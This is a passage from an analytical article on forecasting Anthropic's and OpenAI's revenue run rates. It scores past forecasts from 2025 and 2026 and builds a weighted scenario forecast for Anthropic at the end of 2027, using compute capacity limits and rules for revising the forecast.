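| 20 August | $140 billion | run rate of $65 billion at the end of July |
| 29 August | $138 billion | comparison with its other forecasts |
| 16 October | $112 billion | third-quarter revenue |
| 26 October | $115 billion | first public prospectus |
| 14 November | $128 billion | amended prospectus and a new model |

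FutureSearch's median forecast rose by half in two months, fell by a fifth, and then recovered nearly two-thirds of the fall within four weeks. Forecasts should change when new figures arrive, so these changes alone don't prove that FutureSearch overreacted. Judging that requires comparing the size of each change with how surprising the new figures were.

Trend continuation offers a benchmark. Suppose a forecaster estimates monthly growth from the last m months and extends it for τ more months. If the latest run rate is higher than she expected, it raises her starting point and also her estimate of growth, which she then applies to every remaining month. On a logarithmic scale,

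change in forecast = surprise × (1 + τ ÷ m)

The surprise is the logarithm of the ratio of the actual run rate to the expected one. With ten months of data and ten months to go, the logarithm of the forecast should move by twice the surprise.

The next table applies this to FutureSearch's three main revisions. The expected run rate lies on a path of steady growth from the last known figure to the old median. In the table, m is the number of months since the end of 2025.

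| Revision | Expected run rate | Actual | Surprise | Change by the formula | FutureSearch's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June to 20 August | $53 billion, end of July | $65 billion | +23% | +63% | +51% |
| 29 August to 16 October | $76 billion, end of September | $71 billion | −7% | −12% | −19% |
| 26 October to 14 November | $76 billion, end of October | $81 billion | +7% | +12% | +11% |

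FutureSearch followed the latest figures in all three revisions, but clearly overshot only in October. The August and November revisions were about what the formula recommends. The October cut was more than 50% larger than the formula recommends, and the November rise reversed much of it. FutureSearch had less information in October than the table suggests, because it had third-quarter revenue but not the September run rate, which Ehsan calculated in November. It also adjusted the October forecast to be consistent with its other forecasts.

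Its forecast for Claude Code moved more. The median for May 2027 was $23.5 billion in August, $17.5 billion in mid-October and $26.5 billion in mid-November. The 43% rise between 26 October and 14 November wasn't based on a new measurement of the product, since Anthropic's prospectus gives no revenue figure for Claude Code. Evidence about the whole company was stronger in that period, but it doesn't obviously justify a change in the forecast for one product four times as large as the change for the total.

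Revisions also indicate how wide the original interval should have been. If a forecaster reacts correctly to news, the squares of her log revisions should add up, on average, to the fall in the variance of her forecast. The squares of FutureSearch's six revisions add up to 0.14, and its November interval of $92 billion to $188 billion implies a remaining variance of 0.08. The June forecast should therefore have had a variance of about 0.22, which corresponds to an 80% interval from about $51 billion to $169 billion. This estimate is rough, because there were only six revisions and one large reversal accounts for most of the 0.14.

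### The four approaches from the same starting point

The forecasts in the scored table have different dates and targets, so their errors don't show which approach works best. A fairer test starts every approach from the same figures at the end of 2025, when Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion and OpenAI's about $21 billion.

For trend continuation, the table uses Epoch AI's growth rates of tenfold and 3.4-fold. For company plans, it uses fourfold and 2.2-fold. For base rates, it uses a generous 122% a year, a rate that only the fastest-growing 2% of companies exceeded in Chan and colleagues' data.

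| Approach | Anthropic, end of July | Anthropic, end of October | OpenAI, late August | OpenAI, end of November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continuation | $35 billion (+0.63) | $61 billion (+0.28) | $47 billion (−0.17) | $64 billion (−0.25) |
| Company plans | $20 billion (+1.17) | $29 billion (+1.04) | $36 billion (+0.12) | $43 billion (+0.14) |
| Base rate, fastest 2% | $14 billion (+1.51) | $17 billion (+1.53) | $36 billion (+0.11) | $44 billion (+0.14) |
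| Actual | $65 billion | $81 billion | $40 billion | $50 billion |

For Anthropic, trend continuation gave far better forecasts than the alternatives, but they were still too low. Growth slowed after July, which cut the error by more than half. If Anthropic's run rate grows about 5% a month in November and December, it will reach $90 billion, ten times its level a year earlier. The forecast of tenfold annual growth would then be exactly right after twelve months, although it was too low by almost a factor of two after seven.

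A forecaster who used only the most recent growth would have fared worse in the summer. Extending Anthropic's growth from April to July for two more months gives $97 billion for the end of September, but the actual run rate was $71 billion. If she had then switched to the slow growth of August and September, she would have forecast $74 billion for the end of October, but the run rate jumped to $81 billion. The S-curve fitted to the same slowdown did slightly worse, at $72 billion. Forecasts based on short windows adjust to changes quickly, but in 2026 they adjusted just before growth changed again.

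For OpenAI, the ranking was reversed, and the base rate for fast growers beat trend continuation. Revenue was flat in autumn, so the trend forecast was too high by a factor of 1.3, while the base rate was nearly as accurate as the company's own budget. This is the first time since 2023 that a forecast of slower growth for a leading AI company has beaten the trend over most of a year. The flat revenue could also mean that OpenAI is near the top of an S-curve, but two months of data can't distinguish that from customers moving to a rival.

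Trend continuation was most accurate for the two companies' combined revenue. The trend forecasts for Anthropic in October and OpenAI in November add up to $126 billion, compared with an actual total of about $131 billion. One forecast was too low by $20 billion and the other too high by $14 billion. These errors may have cancelled partly by luck, but they would also cancel if Anthropic won customers from OpenAI, because switching moves revenue between the companies and barely changes the total. Forecasters may therefore do better by estimating the whole market's growth first and then each company's share.

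It is too early to score how well limits on computing capacity predict revenue. Anthropic's orders for computing capacity imply a limit on its sales for the year to September 2027, and nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for 2026 in advance.

### Eleven forecasts, about two outcomes

Nine of the eleven scored forecasts were too low. If the forecasts were independent, this would be good evidence that forecasters underestimate AI revenue, because forecasts equally likely to miss in either direction would produce at least nine low misses only about 3% of the time.

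They are far from independent. Four of them answer the same question about the end of 2025, so they share one outcome. Anthropic's surge in the spring of 2026 decided four more. Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective number of forecasts:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of forecasts and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.7 (an invented but plausible value), eleven forecasts carry about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Adding more forecasts of the same companies would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4.

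Multiplying later forecasts by 1.9, the factor by which the survey's median was too low in 2025, would have given mixed results. Applied to Epoch AI's trend at the start of 2026, this correction would have given a forecast for Anthropic of $66 billion at the end of July, within 2% of the actual figure, and $116 billion at the end of October, too high by a factor of 1.4. For OpenAI, it would have given $123 billion at the end of November, too high by a factor of about two and a half.

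## Combining the approaches into one forecast

In 2026, trend continuation gave the best forecasts for Anthropic and a base rate gave the best for OpenAI. Nobody could have known this at the start of the year. A forecaster can avoid betting on one approach by giving each a share of the probability. Suppose she wants to forecast Anthropic's run rate on 31 December 2027, fourteen months after it stood at $81 billion.

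### How far apart the answers are

| Assumed growth | Calculation, in $ billion | Run rate at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 6% a year, the median for technology companies of this size | 81 × 1.06^(14/12) | $87 billion |
| The pace from the end of July to the end of October 2026 | 81 × (81/65)^(14/3) | $226 billion |
| The average pace from January to October 2026 | 81 × (81/9)^(14/10) | $1.76 trillion |

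The highest answer is 20 times the lowest. The ordinary average of the answers is $690 billion, and most of that comes from the highest. The geometric mean is $325 billion, which is still too high because the third path needs far more computing capacity than Anthropic has ordered. A forecaster should therefore test each path against other evidence before giving it any weight.

### Evidence that combining works

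*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, traces the idea of combining forecasts back at least to 1906, when Francis Galton found that the average of 787 guesses at an ox's weight was very close to the true weight. In the 30 comparisons in J. Scott Armstrong's *Combining Forecasts* (2001), the errors of an equally weighted average were about 12.5% smaller than those of the typical forecast in it, with reductions ranging from 3% to 24%. In the M4 competition of 2018, which Makridakis ran on 100,000 time series, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations.

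Combining forecasts works because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. *Forecast combinations* adds that combining also helps when a trend suddenly breaks, since some methods adapt faster than others.

The forecasts that started from end-of-2025 figures allow a small test of combining the methods. The average absolute log error was 0.33 for trend continuation, 0.62 for company plans and 0.82 for the base rate. Averaging the three forecasts equally on a log scale gave an error of 0.52, which is 12% lower than the average error of the three methods but higher than that of the trend alone. The combined forecast was within 2% of the actual figure for OpenAI, where the methods erred in different directions. For Anthropic, all three forecasts were too low, so averaging could not cancel their errors.

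### Fixing the quantity

The forecast is for run-rate revenue as Anthropic defines it in its prospectus, with sales through cloud platforms booked gross. As Ehsan notes, the figure can include fees from customers whom the company later finds to have broken its usage policy. If Anthropic changes the definition, the forecaster should convert the new figure to the old definition or drop the question.

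Christmas could lower the run rate on 31 December, because the formula counts usage fees over the preceding 28 days. If business use fell by a third in the last week, usage fees for the period would be about 8% lower. Usage brings in 79% of revenue, so the run rate would be almost 7% lower, or $11 billion on a run rate of $165 billion. If Anthropic publishes no figure for 31 December, the forecaster can take the nearest figures on either side and assume steady percentage growth between them.

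### The centre

A damped trend suits the centre of the forecast because Anthropic's growth has slowed since the spring but has not stopped. Extending the growth since late May with damping of 10% a month gives $169 billion at the end of 2027. In this projection, monthly growth falls from 10% in November 2026 to 2.5% in December 2027.

The damping factor is a judgement, but the result doesn't depend entirely on it. Starting from the slower growth of the last three months and damping it by only 5% a month gives $165 billion.

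### The lower tail

Several companies have stopped growing soon after a jump in sales. The table shows how their revenue changed in the next two years.

| Company | Jump | Following year | Year after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilead, hepatitis C drugs | from $0.1 billion to $12.4 billion | +54% | −23% |
| Moderna | 23-fold | +4% | −65% |
| Zoom | +326% | +55% | +7% |
| Peloton | +120% | −11% | −22% |
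| Nvidia | +126% | +114% | +65% |

The last column is the better guide to a run rate. A company that grows quickly during one year ends it with sales above that year's average, so its annual revenue rises the next year even if sales then stay flat. Anthropic's October run rate already includes that effect.

These cases suggest two scenarios. In a stall, Anthropic grows about 6% a year, as Zoom did and as large technology companies usually do, and reaches $87 billion. In a fall, it shrinks by 22% a year, as Peloton and Gilead's hepatitis drugs did, and ends at $61 billion. Three of the five companies shrank in the second year, but people remember them partly because they collapsed, so three in five is too high a probability of a decline for Anthropic. Reasonable weights are 20% for the stall and 5% for the fall.

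Anthropic's contracts would not protect it much. In June 2026 the company had about $10.8 billion of undelivered revenue under contract (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). That is seven weeks of sales at October's pace. It has been offering discounts to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years. Enforcing the usage policy could also remove $4 billion to $6 billion from the run rate.

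### The upper tail

Computing capacity limits how far sales can rise by the end of 2027. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) works out when Anthropic's orders fall due. Its firm long-term purchases come to $29.2 billion in 2027 and $44.4 billion in 2028, so the annual rate should be roughly $37 billion at the end of 2027. Leases that have not yet begun and later commitments add around $19 billion a year, and SpaceX's capacity, at $3.1 billion a month, adds $37 billion a year. The total is about $93 billion a year, compared with $39.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

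The SpaceX capacity is the least certain. Either side can end the two agreements on 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for one and March for the other, so all of that capacity could be gone by June. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to give up this capacity first because it costs more. The next table shows the run rate that each amount of capacity would support.

| Yearly spending on compute at the end of 2027 | At $1.70 of revenue per dollar | At $2.08 | At $3.40 |
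|---|---|---|---|
| $93 billion, with SpaceX | $158 billion | $193 billion | $316 billion |
| $56 billion, without SpaceX | $95 billion | $116 billion | $190 billion |

Anthropic earned $2.08 per compute dollar in the second quarter and $1.70 in the third. The damped trend's $169 billion is achievable if Anthropic keeps the SpaceX capacity or replaces it. Continuing the pace of the last three months to reach $226 billion would require about $2.40 per compute dollar, more than the company has ever earned. The third path, to $1.76 trillion, would require $19 per compute dollar, so it gets no weight in the combined forecast.

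Anthropic could exceed this capacity limit, however. By Kahn's figures, at most a quarter of its spending on compute in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, and most of the rest went on research and training. It could move some of the research and training computers to paying customers. Another $213.8 billion of orders depend on conditions such as a supplier's financing, or can be cancelled. Nearly all of this falls due after September 2027, so some of the capacity might arrive in time.

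Customers' budgets provide a separate check. Heavy users of Claude Code cost their employers up to $18,000 a year, and $226 billion would cover 12.5 million people at that rate. That is about two in five programmers if the world has 30 million of them, or a smaller share if AI agents spread to other office jobs. Prices are also falling. FutureSearch reports that Claude Fable 5.2 launched at list prices 20% below its predecessor's, so customers would have to use 25% more of it to keep revenue level.

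The pace of the last three months gets a 20% weight, and a new product wave like the one coding agents started in late 2025 gets 10%. Such a wave could double revenue per dollar of compute, as customers pay for more valuable work and Anthropic moves computers out of research. That would take the run rate to about $315 billion.

### How wide to make each scenario

Even if a forecaster picks the right scenario, monthly shocks will push the result away from its path. Since May these shocks have had a standard deviation of about 0.08 on a log scale, which implies 0.08 × √14, or 0.30, over fourteen months. Doubling the variance to allow for clustered shocks, as Farmer and Lafond's results suggest, raises the standard deviation to 0.42. An 80% interval for a single scenario then extends a factor of 1.7 above and below its path.

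Other evidence favours wider intervals. Rob Hyndman and colleagues found in 2002 that 95% intervals from a standard family of forecasting methods contained 71% to 87% of outcomes. On 8 April 2026, FutureSearch forecast that Anthropic's market value on its first day of trading would be $643 billion, with an 80% interval from about $330 billion to $1.04 trillion. It had raised the top of that range by almost a fifth within a week. The actual value, on 19 November, was $1.28 trillion, though a single miss is weak evidence that FutureSearch's intervals are generally too narrow.

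### Mixing the scenarios

The chance that the run rate ends below some level x is the weighted sum of the chances in each scenario:

P(run rate < x) = Σ weight × Φ((ln x − ln m) ÷ 0.42)

Here m is the scenario's median, and Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations. The table shows this calculation for $70 billion.

| Scenario | Median | Weight | Chance of ending below $70 billion | Contribution |
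|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | $61 billion | 5% | 63% | 3.1% |
| Stall | $87 billion | 20% | 30% | 6.0% |
| Damped trend | $169 billion | 45% | 2% | 0.8% |
| Recent pace | $226 billion | 20% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| New product wave | $315 billion | 10% | below 0.1% | 0.0% |

The contributions add up to 10%, so $70 billion is the bottom of the 80% interval. Repeating the calculation for other levels gives a median of $165 billion and an upper end of $340 billion, to the nearest $5 billion. The forecast also gives a 14% chance that Anthropic will be smaller at the end of 2027 than it was in October 2026, and a 2% chance that its run rate will be above $500 billion.

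The weights are judgements, so it is worth seeing how much they matter.

| Weights (fall, stall, damped, recent pace, wave) | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen: 5, 20, 45, 20, 10 | $165 billion | $70 billion to $340 billion |
| Sceptical: 10, 40, 35, 10, 5 | $125 billion | $55 billion to $280 billion |
| Optimistic: 3, 12, 35, 30, 20 | $195 billion | $85 billion to $390 billion |
| Equal: 20 each | $150 billion | $55 billion to $370 billion |
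| Damped trend only | $170 billion | $100 billion to $290 billion |

Doubling the weight on a stall or fall lowers the median by a quarter. Every interval in the table includes the range from $100 billion to $280 billion, so people who disagree about the weights should still agree that an outcome in that range would be unsurprising.

### Checking the result

The damped path is close to forecasts made in other ways. It reaches $134 billion at the end of May 2027, compared with FutureSearch's median of $128 billion. It implies recognised revenue of about $118 billion in the year to September 2027, and Anthropic's compute orders for that year would support about $119 billion at $1.70 of revenue per dollar of compute. For calendar year 2027, it implies about $138 billion. Goldman Sachs, the lead bank on Anthropic's share sale, gave a prospective investor a figure of $136 billion for that year,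 according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Goldman Sachs projects Anthropic revenue above $600B by 2030* (2026).

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since all these forecasters started from the same published run rates. Goldman also had a reason to be optimistic, although its 2026 revenue forecast of $52 billion looks too low. That forecast leaves $18.8 billion for the fourth quarter, but revenue would reach about $20 billion even if it stayed at October's pace.

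A hindcast is a harder test. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion and had grown ninefold in a year. With the same 10% monthly damping, the forecast for the end of October 2026 would have been $26 billion, less than a third of the actual $81 billion. Even the top of the 80% interval, roughly twice the central forecast, would have been far too low. The same method would have forecast $39 billion for OpenAI at the end of November, compared with an actual figure of about $50 billion. The Anthropic miss is the best argument for keeping 30% of the weight on the two fastest scenarios, even though the compute orders make them look hard to reach.

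### Weights for other horizons

The trend's weight should fall for dates further ahead, because errors in the growth rate build up. The next table shows the 80% interval, widened to allow for clustered shocks, for an undamped trend fitted to the data since May. The weights for the ends of 2026 and 2029 are judgements too.

| Forecast for | Trend's interval, either way | Damped trend or recent pace | Stall or fall | New waves |
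|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | a factor of 1.3 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| End of 2027 | a factor of 3.3 | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| End of 2029 | a factor of about 20 | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Over two months, Anthropic can't add much capacity and few customers will change their plans, so a forecaster can rely almost entirely on the recent trend. Orders for computing capacity are most useful for forecasts about a year ahead. For 2029, she has to rely more on how past companies grew and on how much customers can afford to spend. She also gives more weight to new waves of growth, since several products that don't yet exist could launch within three years.

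Published forecasts spread out in the same way. In August 2026, investors were valuing Anthropic on 2028 revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion, according to Wang (2026) in *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say*. That would be growth of a little over 40% from Goldman's 2027 forecast of $136 billion. Goldman expected $442 billion in 2029 and, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue*, about $685 billion in 2030. Growing from $136 billion to $685 billion would take 71% a year for three years, far above anything in Mauboussin and colleagues' records for companies of this size. A forecaster can accept Goldman's 2027 figure and still give its 2030 figure a low probability.

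### Deciding in advance what would change the forecast

Forecasters tend to overreact to the latest number, as FutureSearch did in October 2026. A rule written beforehand makes this less likely. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so its quarterly accounts will supply most of the numbers.

On the damped path, revenue is about $21 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026, $27 billion in the first quarter of 2027 and $33 billion in the second. Quarterly growth falls from 28% in the first quarter of 2027 to 20% in the second and 14% in the third. Because the forecast already includes two quarters of slowing growth, such a slowdown is not by itself a reason to lower it, but it is if Anthropic's computers are also idle.

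| Reading | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|
| Revenue for the fourth quarter of 2026 is below $19 billion | Sales must have fallen after October, so move 15 points from the two trend scenarios to the stall |
| Growth slows for two quarters, and revenue per compute dollar drops below $1.70 although Anthropic is buying less short-term capacity | Capacity is idle, so switch to the sceptical weights |
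| Growth slows for two quarters, but revenue per compute dollar holds steady and new capacity is late | Supply is short, so keep the weights and move the growth to later months |
| Anthropic or SpaceX ends their agreements before replacement capacity arrives | Halve the weights on the recent pace and the new wave, and give the difference to the damped trend |
| The run rate grows more than 10% a month for two months, mostly because existing customers spend more | A new wave may have begun, so switch to the optimistic weights |
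| One of the five largest customers leaves | Lower the starting level by that customer's share, which averages 5%, and keep the weights |

When an ordinary run-rate figure comes out, the forecaster can update the scenario weights with Bayes' rule, multiplying each weight by how likely the figure was under that scenario and then rescaling the weights to add up to 100%. Suppose the run rate is $90 billion at the end of March 2027. The damped trend implies $120 billion by then. If growth is steady within each of the other scenarios, the fall implies $73 billion, the stall $83 billion, the recent pace $117 billion and the new wave $132 billion. The $90 billion figure therefore raises the combined weight on a stall or fall from 25% to 37%.

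She then restarts every path from $90 billion, and the median for the end of 2027 drops from $165 billion to about $120 billion. About four-fifths of that drop comes from the lower starting level and the rest from the new weights. The Christmas holidays make the run rate for 31 December 2026 less reliable than the March figure, so a disappointing December figure should change the weights only if January's usage is also weak.
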